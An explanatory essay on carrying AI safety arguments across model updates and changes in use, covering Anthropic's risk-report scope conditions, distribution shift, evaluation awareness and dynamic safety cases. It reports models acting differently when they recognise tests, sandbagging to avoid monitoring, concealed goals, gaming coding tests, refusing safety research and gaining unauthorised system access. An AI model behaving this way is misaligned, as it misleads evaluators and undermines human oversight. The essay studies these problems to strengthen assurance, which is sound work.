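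Their formula also gives a lower figure for the refund agent than adding the doubts does. When the manager began 90 percent confident that the old agent's failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000, the clean test left her at least 99.3 percent confident that it was at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose she was also 90 percent confident before the test that the new agent would be no worse. Adding the two doubts, 0.7 percent and 10 percent, would leave about 89 percent confidence that the new agent also fails at most once in 1,000 tasks, but the formula guarantees only 85 percent.

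The gap arises because her beliefs allow for a case in which the old agent practically never fails and the new one fails slightly more than once in 1,000 tasks. Such an old agent was bound to pass, so the clean test raises the probability of this case from 10 to 14 percent. Subtracting 10 points is valid only if she is still 90 percent confident in the update after seeing the old agent's results.

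A longer clean record for the old agent can lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one, because the better the old agent turns out to be, the harder it is for a new one to match it. If the old agent had completed 30,000 tasks without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in the new one would be only 28 percent.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this paradox by requiring a stronger belief about the update. The assessor must be 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one turns out to be. A long clean record for the old version can then no longer count against the update. If that record is unlimited, the earlier formula for a single version gives the minimum confidence in the new one, using confidence that the update did no harm in place of prior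 confidence in the system. Without any tests of the new version, this minimum equals the confidence in the update, so even a perfect history can guarantee the manager no more than 90 percent confidence in the updated agent. The guarantee rises to 92 percent after 300 clean tasks on the new version and to 95 percent after about 830.

The stronger belief is easiest to justify when an update only adds protection. If the shop installs an independent program that can block refunds but can't issue them, the new system should issue a wrongful refund only where the old one would have too. Replacing the language model offers no such guarantee, because the new model may fix many kinds of mistake and still introduce a new one.

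A new model that makes fewer mistakes can still make the whole system less safe. Suppose the old model attempts 100 wrongful refunds in a million tasks and a monitor stops 90 of them. The new model attempts only 40 in the same number of tasks, but they look more plausible, so the monitor stops only 20. The number of wrongful refunds that go through doubles from 10 to 20.

Developers can also limit how much the new version does while evidence about it builds up. Salako and Muhammad describe one such method, "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed for driverless cars. The developer releases the system in stages and, before each stage, cautiously estimates the chance that it will get through a limited period of use without a failure.

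Suppose that the manager was 90 percent sure from the start that the new agent would never take a harmful action, and assumes the worst about the remaining 10 percent. After 3,000 clean tasks, she can calculate the least chance that the next stage will also be clean:

| Tasks in the next stage | Least chance of no harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 99.6% |
| 3,000 | 97.4% |
| 30,000 | 92.7% |

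Whether she can justify the next stage depends on its size compared with the clean record so far. She could begin with a few hundred customers and expand as the record grows. But if the supplier replaces the model every 3,000 tasks and she has no good argument for carrying the old record over, she can never justify the larger stages.

### Which versions does a safety argument cover?

Anthropic had to deal with a similar problem in its pilot report, without failure counts to work from. The report argues that Claude Opus 4 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It also has a scope of applicability, the written conditions under which the argument is said to cover other models. Anthropic lists 13 conditions, each with examples of what would put it in doubt until somebody investigated:

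| Condition | Example of what would put it in doubt |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has audited every widely used new model for misalignment | Staff or customers widely use a newly fine-tuned model without an audit |
| Nobody knows of further dangerous goals in the model | A new audit reports worrying findings |
| The audit can detect dangerous goals | A deliberately misaligned model gets past the whole audit |
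| Capability tests can detect skills, such as deception, that would defeat the audit | A new method at least halves Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test |
| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress, or mostly stops being readable |
| The model isn't much weaker than expected | Risky skills peak early in fine-tuning and then decline without explanation |
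| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a risky setting |
| People take part in critical safety and security research | A model does nearly all the work and no expert regularly checks it |
| Security makes it hard to plant hidden flaws in software | A model of similar ability plants one that works |
| Security makes it hard to steal the model's weights | A model of similar ability manages to copy them out |
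| No major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions | Credible reports say that a government using Claude relies on a language model in this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale | Credible information shows that one does, and Anthropic can't prevent it |
| Progress is gradual | A model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model, or an equivalent jump in initial training |

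Many of these conditions concern circumstances outside the model. The argument could stop applying to an unchanged Opus 4 if a government started relying on the model or too few engineers were watching what it did.

The condition on gradual progress compares each model with the last one covered, so on its own it would allow a series of nearly fivefold jumps. The condition on reasoning prevents this by comparing every new model with Opus 4. Without this fixed comparison, a developer could extend the same safety argument indefinitely, step by step.

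The audit requirement exempts "patch" training runs that use less than 5 percent of the original model's fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic does not expect to change how aligned the model is. Training on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code would almost certainly have met the compute limit. The exemption therefore depends on whether staff can predict which small changes are harmless, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that such predictions can be wrong.

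Anthropic concluded that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1. It had run a smaller audit on that model, including automated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and found no major new concerns. Opus 4.1 also scored no higher than Opus 4 on SHADE-Arena. Because Anthropic expected the two models to behave similarly, it considered the smaller audit enough for roughly the same level of confidence. For several of the other conditions, such as those on security and government use, it stated only that nothing had changed.

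The report does not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. Anthropic wrote that the report would need at least minor revisions to include them. These exclusions show that Anthropic was willing to apply its conditions against its own models. They are weaker evidence that the conditions would catch an unexpected change, because Anthropic had released all three newer models before it finished the report.

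In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that Opus 4.1 was within the report's scope and that the risk would be low for other models that met the report's conditions. It found no significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning on either point.

The public can't fully check this verdict and has to trust Anthropic on how similar the models are, because METR relied partly on information that Anthropic removed from the published report. This included details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and an estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had gone into Opus 4 than into Sonnet 3.7. METR thought it reasonable to keep these details private, but said they were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. METR itself could not directly verify the compute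 estimates.

### The argument from similarity

A continuity argument infers that a new version is safe because it resembles earlier ones that behaved well. In the pilot report, Anthropic used its experience with Sonnet 3.7 to support its conclusions about Opus 4. The 2026 report argues in the same way from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6:

1. Many people used Opus 4.5, sometimes for important work, and researchers looked hard for signs of dangerous goals.
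2. If the model had been consistently pursuing such goals, somebody would probably have noticed warning signs, and nobody did.
3. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and abilities, so a dramatic change in its goals is unlikely.
4. Testing would probably have caught a smaller change.

Anthropic warns that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't be used to show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It works only if the developer has experience with a similar model that isn't much weaker. Anthropic adds that secret tampering with the training data could change a model's goals even if its abilities and training methods stayed the same.

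Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 directly, so the argument is only part of its case. But how reassuring those tests are depends on how much confidence was justified beforehand. Suppose an assessment catches four out of five dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If similarity to Opus 4.5 justifies 90 percent confidence that Opus 4.6 is safe, a pass raises that to about 98 percent. If the model were unfamiliar and confidence started at 50 percent, a pass would raise it only to about 83 percent.

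Anthropic's own findings give some reason to doubt the third step. The pilot report says that its conclusions do not automatically extend to similar models because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. The 2026 report uses Opus 4.5's poor performance at subtle scheming as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not consistently deceive its testers. Yet a targeted test found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic called this concerning but thought the ability was still too limited to undermine its conclusions. That judgment depends on tests of Opus 4.6 itself, because the two models were not so similar in this skill.

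The fourth step has a partial counterexample. In Vending-Bench 2, which was not designed to test alignment, Opus 4.6 behaved in mildly concerning ways that Anthropic would not have expected from its main alignment tests. This shows that those tests can miss a difference in behaviour.

A more general objection is that abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, progress usually looked smooth.

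This reply is less comforting for safety, because an attack that nearly works and one that works have very different consequences. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps and a model must get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, its chance of completing the plan rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. Meanwhile, the developer might see only steady improvement on short tasks. Anthropic's case for Opus 4 depended partly on the model being unreliable at long and complex tasks, so a jump like this could quickly weaken that case.

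A change in goals could be even harder to detect. A model might have a harmful goal but behave well as long as it expects to be caught. Several versions could then have equally clean records until one could act undetected. Anthropic accepts that good behaviour in use would not rule this out, but argues that models at or below the current level are very unlikely to develop such a strategy without some earlier failures revealing it. It says that limited inspection of recent models' internal workings offers further reassurance. METR also relied partly on experience with earlier models when it judged that Opus 4 was unlikely to be hiding misaligned reasoning. If several generations of models had concealed the same problem, both organisations could be wrong for the same reason.

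METR recommends that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models will perform before testing them. This would test the continuity argument better than deciding afterwards that two versions are similar enough. When Anthropic checked Opus 4.1 against its conditions, it reported that the model had performed as expected, but acknowledged that its forecasts were not very precise. If Anthropic wrote down a predicted range for the next model's score on hidden side tasks, a surprising jump would be much harder to explain away.

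## What remains of a claim when the conditions of use differ from the tests?

The refund agent can become less safe without any update. Suppose it takes a harmful action on 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks and on 3 in 100 fraud attempts, and that fraud makes up 1 percent of tasks at the time of the test. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0004.

An agent with this rate completes 3,000 tasks without harm about 30 percent of the time, so the shop's clean test was quite possible. Then fraudsters hear that the shop pays out easily, and fraud rises to 20 percent of tasks. The failure rate becomes

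0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.03 ≈ 0.006,

which is fifteen times higher. In a year of a million tasks, the shop would see about 6,100 harmful actions instead of 400. The manager's claim of at most 1 in 1,000 was true and is now false, although the agent handles each kind of request exactly as it did before.

Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs in the tests and the inputs in use. The manager can't prevent one, but she can sometimes limit how much it could weaken her claim.

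### Two bounds on the new failure rate

For each kind of task *x*, *P*(*x*) is its share of the tests, *Q*(*x*) is its share in use, and *f*(*x*) is the agent's failure rate on it. The overall failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all kinds in the tests, and the sum of *Q*(*x*)*f*(*x*) in use.

If no kind has become more than *M* times as common, then *Q*(*x*) is at most *M* × *P*(*x*) for every kind, so the new rate is at most *M* times the old one. Fraud has become 20 times as common and ordinary requests slightly less common, so *M* is 20 and the new rate is at most 20 × 0.0004 = 0.008. The true new rate is 0.006. But the manager doesn't know the old rate, only that her test ruled out rates above 1 in 1,000, so she can rule out only new rates above 1 in 50. To rule out new rates above 1 in 1,000, she would have needed about 60,000 clean tasks before the change.

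The other bound uses the total variation distance between the two patterns of use, which is the sum of the increases in share of the kinds that have become more common. Here it is 0.19, because fraud's share has risen by 19 percentage points. The change in the failure rate is the sum of [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)]*f*(*x*). Kinds that have become less common cannot increase this sum, and no kind can have a failure rate above 1, so the overall rate rises by at most 0.19, a bound too loose to be useful to the shop.

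Which bound is better depends on the change. In each row below, the old failure rate is 0.04 percent:

| Change in use | Bound from the largest factor | Bound from total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud rises from 1% to 2% of tasks | 0.08% | 1.04% |
| Fraud rises from 1% to 20% | 0.8% | 19% |
| A kind of task absent from the tests makes up 0.05% | none | 0.09% |
| A kind of task absent from the tests makes up 20% | none | 20% |

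The factor bound works when familiar tasks become more common, but it is useless when a new kind appears. The total variation bound works for new kinds if they are very rare. Neither helps much when a new kind becomes common, unless something else limits how often the agent can fail on it. For example, if the manager could show that the agent fails no more than 3 times in 100 on any kind of task, she could multiply the total variation distance by 0.03, and the possible rise would shrink from 0.19 to 0.0057.

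Both bounds also assume that the failure rate within each kind stays the same. If fraudsters switch from clumsy fakes to good ones, the system will fail on fraud more often even if fraud's share of cases doesn't change. The manager could split fraud into finer kinds, but many of those would be missing from her tests. Sorting cases into coarse kinds can make a shift look smaller than it is but never larger, so a small measured difference between tests and use doesn't prove that the real difference is small.

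The shop would do better to test fraud separately. Its 3,000 tasks included only about 30 fraud attempts, and an agent that fails on 3 in 100 such attempts would handle all 30 without a failure about 40 percent of the time. It would handle 300 staged attempts without a failure about once in 9,000 tries. A manager with separate limits for fraud and ordinary tasks can recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes.

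### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to the system's individual answers. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

Suppose a program scores how badly each of two verdicts, "entitled" and "not entitled", fits a refund request. Staff run it on 999 past requests with known correct verdicts, record the score of each correct verdict, and use the 950th lowest score as a cutoff. For a new request, the program keeps every verdict that scores at or below the cutoff. If "entitled" is the only verdict kept, the agent pays the refund. Otherwise, a person decides.

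The method keeps the correct verdict at least 95 percent of the time, even if the scoring program is poor. Counting the new request, there are 1,000 correct-verdict scores, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has at least a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 950. A poor program will keep both verdicts more often and send more work to staff.

This reasoning requires the requests to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Requests from before and after a wave of fraud are not exchangeable. The 95 percent is also an average over all requests. While fraud is at 1 percent, the program could discard the correct verdict on every fraud attempt and still reach 95 percent by doing well on ordinary requests. At 20 percent fraud, the same program would keep the correct verdict only 77 percent of the time, just above the 76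 percent minimum given by the total variation bound.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, shows how to restore the guarantee. Suppose requests with photographs go from 1 to 20 percent of the total. To match the new mix, each past request with a photograph gets a weight of 20, and each one without gets 0.81. The guarantee holds again if these weights are correct and a request with a photograph is as likely to be fraudulent as before. It fails if fraud has also become more common among requests with photographs. Even when the guarantee holds, the result is less precise, because about ten of the 999 past requests now carry a fifth of the weight. This makes the sample roughly as informative as 215 equally weighted requests.

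*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, removes the need to know the shift. Their program starts with a working miss rate of, say, 5 percent and adjusts it after every request. When it discards the correct verdict, it lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points and so keeps more verdicts. When it keeps the correct verdict, it raises the working rate by 0.05 points. These adjustments cancel out when the program misses one request in 20. With adjustments of this size, the average miss rate over 10,000 requests is certain to be within about one percentage point of 5 percent, even if an adversary chose the requests.

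That is a strong guarantee about a long-run average, but it doesn't cover the next request, and the misses may all come in one week. The program also needs the correct verdict each time. If nobody discovers a fraud, the program counts it as a success and becomes less cautious. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed margin of error would shrink to the size of the target only after about a million requests.

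### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the refund agent is more careful when a task looks like a test, running another 30,000 such tasks will only give the manager a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

The difference can be almost total. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of the model's work and guess which came from tests. They labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Even at the lower figure, records that don't look like tests are 86 times as common in real use. If the failure rate depended only on this difference,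 a limit of 1 in 1,000 in the tests would become a limit of about 1 in 12 in use. For test sets with 100 percent recognition, there would be no limit at all. (A copy that reads a finished record and is asked to classify it may notice more than the model did while working.)

OpenAI reported in December 2026 that newer models detect tests more often. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) says that this ability has increased with every generation, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. In earlier work, OpenAI found that o3 and later models came to reason more about whether they were being tested during training meant to improve their capabilities. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to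 nearly the American level within months.

Some models behave better when they are told that they are being tested. *WARP*, a study of AI agents that use web browsers, measured how often planted instructions could hijack six models. On one benchmark, telling the models that they were being evaluated lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated message of the same length did not lower it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57 percent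 of the time without it and 53 percent with it.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models performed on a test of whether they respect warnings with how they handled similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 points, though the test and real situations matched only approximately. Performance depended on what a model thought the test was for. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed the purpose succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they took genuine warnings for attacks. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated did not change performance significantly, but naming the right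 purpose raised it substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

A developer therefore has to measure the effect of evaluation awareness for each model and kind of test, rather than subtract a fixed safety margin. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that Anthropic has not done this for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But it gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, which a reader would need to know to adjust her confidence in the audit.

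Counting how often models mention a test is not enough either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without saying so, and anyone who reads only its output will miss this. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model could also do badly on a test on purpose to hide dangerous abilities, either because somebody told it to or to avoid closer monitoring. A clean result would then be misleading about what the model can do as well as what it tends to do.

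*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys three remedies: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. It argues that conclusions from tests are not valid without such measures. That seems too sweeping as a claim about every test, since Hsu and Arnesen found that awareness alone made no significant difference in theirs, but it is fair for a test whose developer hasn't checked whether awareness affects the results.

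### How well tests have predicted real use

In February 2026, Anthropic stated that its past models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing and use, including high-stakes use by customers. It based this on monitoring and many informal reports from users. Problems that appeared after release had generally appeared in testing too, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The closest to a counterexample was Claude Opus 4.5, which sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic's staff missed this, but AISI found it before the public release.

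This is real evidence, because it covers very wide use of several models, but how much it should reassure anyone depends on the kind of change. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model behaves much worse in use than in tests, and that if it does, there is an 80 percent chance that reports would reveal it. If no such reports arrive, her estimate falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If instead the model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be noticed, so that reports would have only a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, their absence lowers her estimate only to about 9 percent.

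The statement also contains no rates, and "major" is open to interpretation. The refund agent's behaviour on each kind of task never changed, yet its overall failure rate rose fifteenfold. Hsu and Arnesen's gaps of up to 37 points appeared only in a systematic comparison of tests with use, though they were in another company's models and in the reassuring direction.

Later events fit the statement but show its limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents that summer in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had found both tendencies in earlier tests and described them in system cards, the documents that accompany its models,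 but knowing about them did not prevent the incidents once the models could reach the internet. In August, Anthropic also listed as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Numerical forecasts are easier to check. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results in real use. Over three releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. GPT-5.2 appeared aware of a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real conversations, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures.

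In their worst forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real software. If the simulation had been perfect, the change in conversations would have thrown the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

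That is much milder than the refund shop's fifteenfold rise, but it describes ordinary ChatGPT conversations between two releases, without business customers or file attachments. Rates of misbehaviour also varied during a single model's lifetime, often by more than they differed between successive models, although OpenAI was changing its standing instructions during that time. Overall, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it beat the assumption of no change in 8 of 11 categories.

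A model may behave differently in actual use even if it believes a simulation is real. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this a mismatch between evaluation and deployment. For example, a test in which the model designs a company's security systems may be poor evidence of its behaviour in a different security job, however realistic the test is.

### Drift through memory and long use

An agent with a memory can cause its own distribution shift, because its notes from earlier tasks are part of its input. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that did this when it learned to give refunds for high ratings.

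Suppose each task has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaving a bad lesson in the refund agent's memory, which permanently raises its failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If staff clear the memory before every test task, they will never see the effect. If they run 3,000 tasks in a row without clearing it, the agent has a 14 percent chance of picking up the bad lesson. After 20,000 real tasks, the chance is 63 percent, and the expected failure rate is about 1 in 160.

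Testing for this directly would take a long time, because each run of 20,000 tasks now counts as a single trial. To rule out, at the 95 percent confidence level, a more than 1 in 10 chance that the agent goes wrong within 20,000 tasks, the shop would need 29 clean runs of that length. Checking them at two minutes per task would take over 19,000 hours. Changing the agent would take less work. If the shop cleared the agent's memory after every 1,000 tasks, a bad lesson would last at most 1,000 tasks, and the average failure rate would be about 1 in 2,900. Staff could also test complete cycles of 1,000 tasks, which would be a fair sample of the agent's entire period of use, provided the customers stayed the same.

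Customers change over time, partly because of the agent. Fraudsters come back to a shop that pays them, so the agent's failures change the requests it gets. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), by Li, Jiang and Liu, describes a similar loop between a chatbot and its user. Someone repeatedly asks whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider other explanations.

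A test that grades replies one by one can't detect cumulative harm, because no single reply is a failure. Li and colleagues conclude that a clean sample of outputs is not enough to show that a system is safe for sustained use. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and they don't assume that repeated use is harmful. People often want advice to change their minds, and studies have found that AI companions can make users feel less lonely for a while. To test for cumulative harm, a developer would have to define the harmful outcome in advance and then follow users over time.

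### Does a probability mean anything if nobody knows what will change?

The manager can allow for a rise in fraud because she has thought of it. It is harder to allow for a change that nobody has described. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that for some questions, such as the prospect of a European war or the rate of interest 20 years ahead, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". On this view, the manager should refuse to give a failure rate for next year, because any figure would be a guess presented as a measurement.

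A Bayesian would reply that she can't avoid the question. Suppose the agent saves the shop $1 per task and each harmful action costs $200. Leaving it on makes financial sense only if she expects fewer than 1 harmful action in 200 tasks. Refusing to state a probability hides her assumption, so nobody can challenge it. Frank Ramsey made the general point in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, where he measured beliefs by the bets a person would accept.

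But her decision reveals only that she expects a rate below 1 in 200, not an exact probability. This is an argument for giving a range, an approach that Peter Walley developed in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). If she knows the failure rate for each kind of task but can say only that fraud will make up between 1 and 20 percent of tasks, the overall rate will be between 0.04 and 0.6 percent. That range includes her break-even point of 0.5 percent, so it doesn't settle the decision, but it shows that the decision depends on whether fraud exceeds about 16 percent of tasks. A single average would hide this. If the change is completely unknown, however, the range runs from zero to 100 percent and is no more useful than refusing to give an estimate.

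Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts are "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution" and are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. The manager could similarly claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 200 as long as fraud stays below 16 percent and no new kind of request appears. A conditional claim like this is more precise than a wide range, and staff can check whether the conditions still hold.

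A conditional claim can still mislead a board that forgets the conditions. If the manager is 95 percent confident in her claim when the conditions hold, and 80 percent confident that they will hold all year, her confidence that the agent will meet the target throughout the year could be as low as 76 percent. She should report both figures where she has some basis for them, as she does for fraud, because the shop has years of records. She has no comparable record of how often models behave well in tests and badly when they think nobody is watching, since successful concealment would leave the same clean record as good behaviour. For that condition, refusing to give a number, as Keynes did, is more defensible than inventing 80 percent, but the board still needs to know that the 95 percent depends on the condition holding.

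## How can a safety case be kept up to date after release?

Six months after release, the manager's claim of a failure rate below 1 in 200 is only as reliable as the last check of its conditions, such as fraud staying under 16 percent of tasks. Safety engineers have not always planned for such checks. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a traditional view in which a safety case provides enough confidence to approve a system and then rarely changes. On this view, an argument that has to change because of experience in operation was invalid to begin with.

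In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers tie important claims to things they can measure while the system runs and set thresholds at which they reopen the argument. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a talk based on the paper, Habli divides the work into four steps. Engineers identify the uncertain points in the argument, monitor data about them, analyse how the data affect their confidence, and respond.

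Habli gives two examples of rules for the last step. If air traffic becomes denser than was assumed, software removes the branch of the argument that depends on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set value, the software gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence. The refund shop could have a rule like the first for fraud. If staff review 200 tasks a day, a week's reviews estimate the share of tasks involving fraud to within about two percentage points. The manager could reopen the safety case when the estimate reaches 12 percent, which would give her some time before fraud reaches 16 percent.

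### Choosing what to measure

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated amount of use. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using cameras and a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. The target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations, so the obvious indicator is a count of departures over a million operations.

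That indicator is slow and unreliable. An aircraft that exactly met the target would exceed the limit, with two or more departures in a million operations, about 26 percent of the time. An aircraft twice as dangerous would stay within the limit about 41 percent of the time. Denney and Pai therefore also set indicators for the safeguards that act before an accident, such as how often the neural network fails to disengage when it should. These failures can be much more common than accidents, so engineers learn from them sooner.

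Such indicators can also reveal what Denney and Pai call practical drift, which they compare to driving with the flow of traffic when everyone is speeding. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so its operators let them stray a little further from the centre line. Nothing bad happens, and the new limit becomes normal. After several such changes, the aircraft is riskier than the one that regulators approved, even though it has still had no accidents.

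Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a system for revising a safety case partly automatically. The system links claims to live metrics through "Checkable Safety Arguments" and "Safety Performance Indicators". Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a cyber-related case.

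Lee and colleagues add a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer has to show that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not statistically significantly worse than the old one, that live indicators are within limits declared beforehand, and that somebody approved the revised case.

The second condition is too easy to meet with a small sample. If the old refund agent took three harmful actions in 3,000 tasks and the new one took nine, the difference would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent significance threshold, so the update would pass. For systems that replace human work, Lee and colleagues use a better test, in which the developer must show that the new system is not worse by more than a stated margin. The same test would suit updates, and a small sample would then make it harder for the developer to pass.

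Other research addresses what happens after an indicator changes. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses live indicators to update the belief, disbelief and uncommitted belief attached to a claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how to find which parts of a case an update affects and decide, partly by cost, which evidence to renew first. However, applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people.

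### Evidence with an expiry date

The Evidence Validity Register, which Srivastava proposed in November 2026, lists the evidence behind a decision to use a system. Each entry is "pinned", meaning it records the exact configured system that produced the evidence. It also includes an owner, the test conditions, a review date and, optionally, an expiry date for the evidence.

Each entry also lists the components the evidence depends on and labels each dependency critical, relevant or peripheral. A major change to a component invalidates evidence that depends on it critically. Evidence for which the component is relevant needs a retest, and evidence for which it is peripheral needs only a review, in which a person confirms that the evidence still holds. For a minor change, the effect is one step milder in each case, and for a patch it is two steps milder.

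Suppose the shop gives its agent a new tool for issuing store credit, and the manager classes this as a major change to the agent's tools:

| Evidence | Declared dependency on the tools | Effect of the new tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean test of 3,000 tasks | Critical | Invalid |
| Test of how many planted failures staff catch | Relevant | Retest |
| Forced attempts to exceed the refund limit, all blocked | Peripheral | Review |
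| Drill in which staff switched the agent off | None | No effect |

The first row means the claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 goes back to "unresolved", and whoever authorised the agent has to review that decision. The second row matters too, because staff who can spot a wrongful refund may not recognise a wrongful credit. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence awaiting a retest can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but it can't support giving the system more authority. The new tool gives the agent more authority, so the shop has to run both tests before switching it on for general use.

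The review in the third row could reveal the most serious problem. The server-side check still blocks refunds above the limit, so the old evidence about it is correct. But store credit may go through different software that has no such check. If so, the agent has a new way to give away more than the limit.

The register works only if people fill it in well. An entry that declares no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, but an entry that lists some dependencies and omits the important one appears unaffected when that one changes. The manager could also call the new tool a minor change, and the 3,000-task test would then need only a retest and could support the old authorisation until then. The register also doesn't add up small changes. Confidence can decline a little with each patch, but Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on how many it accepts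 before retesting.

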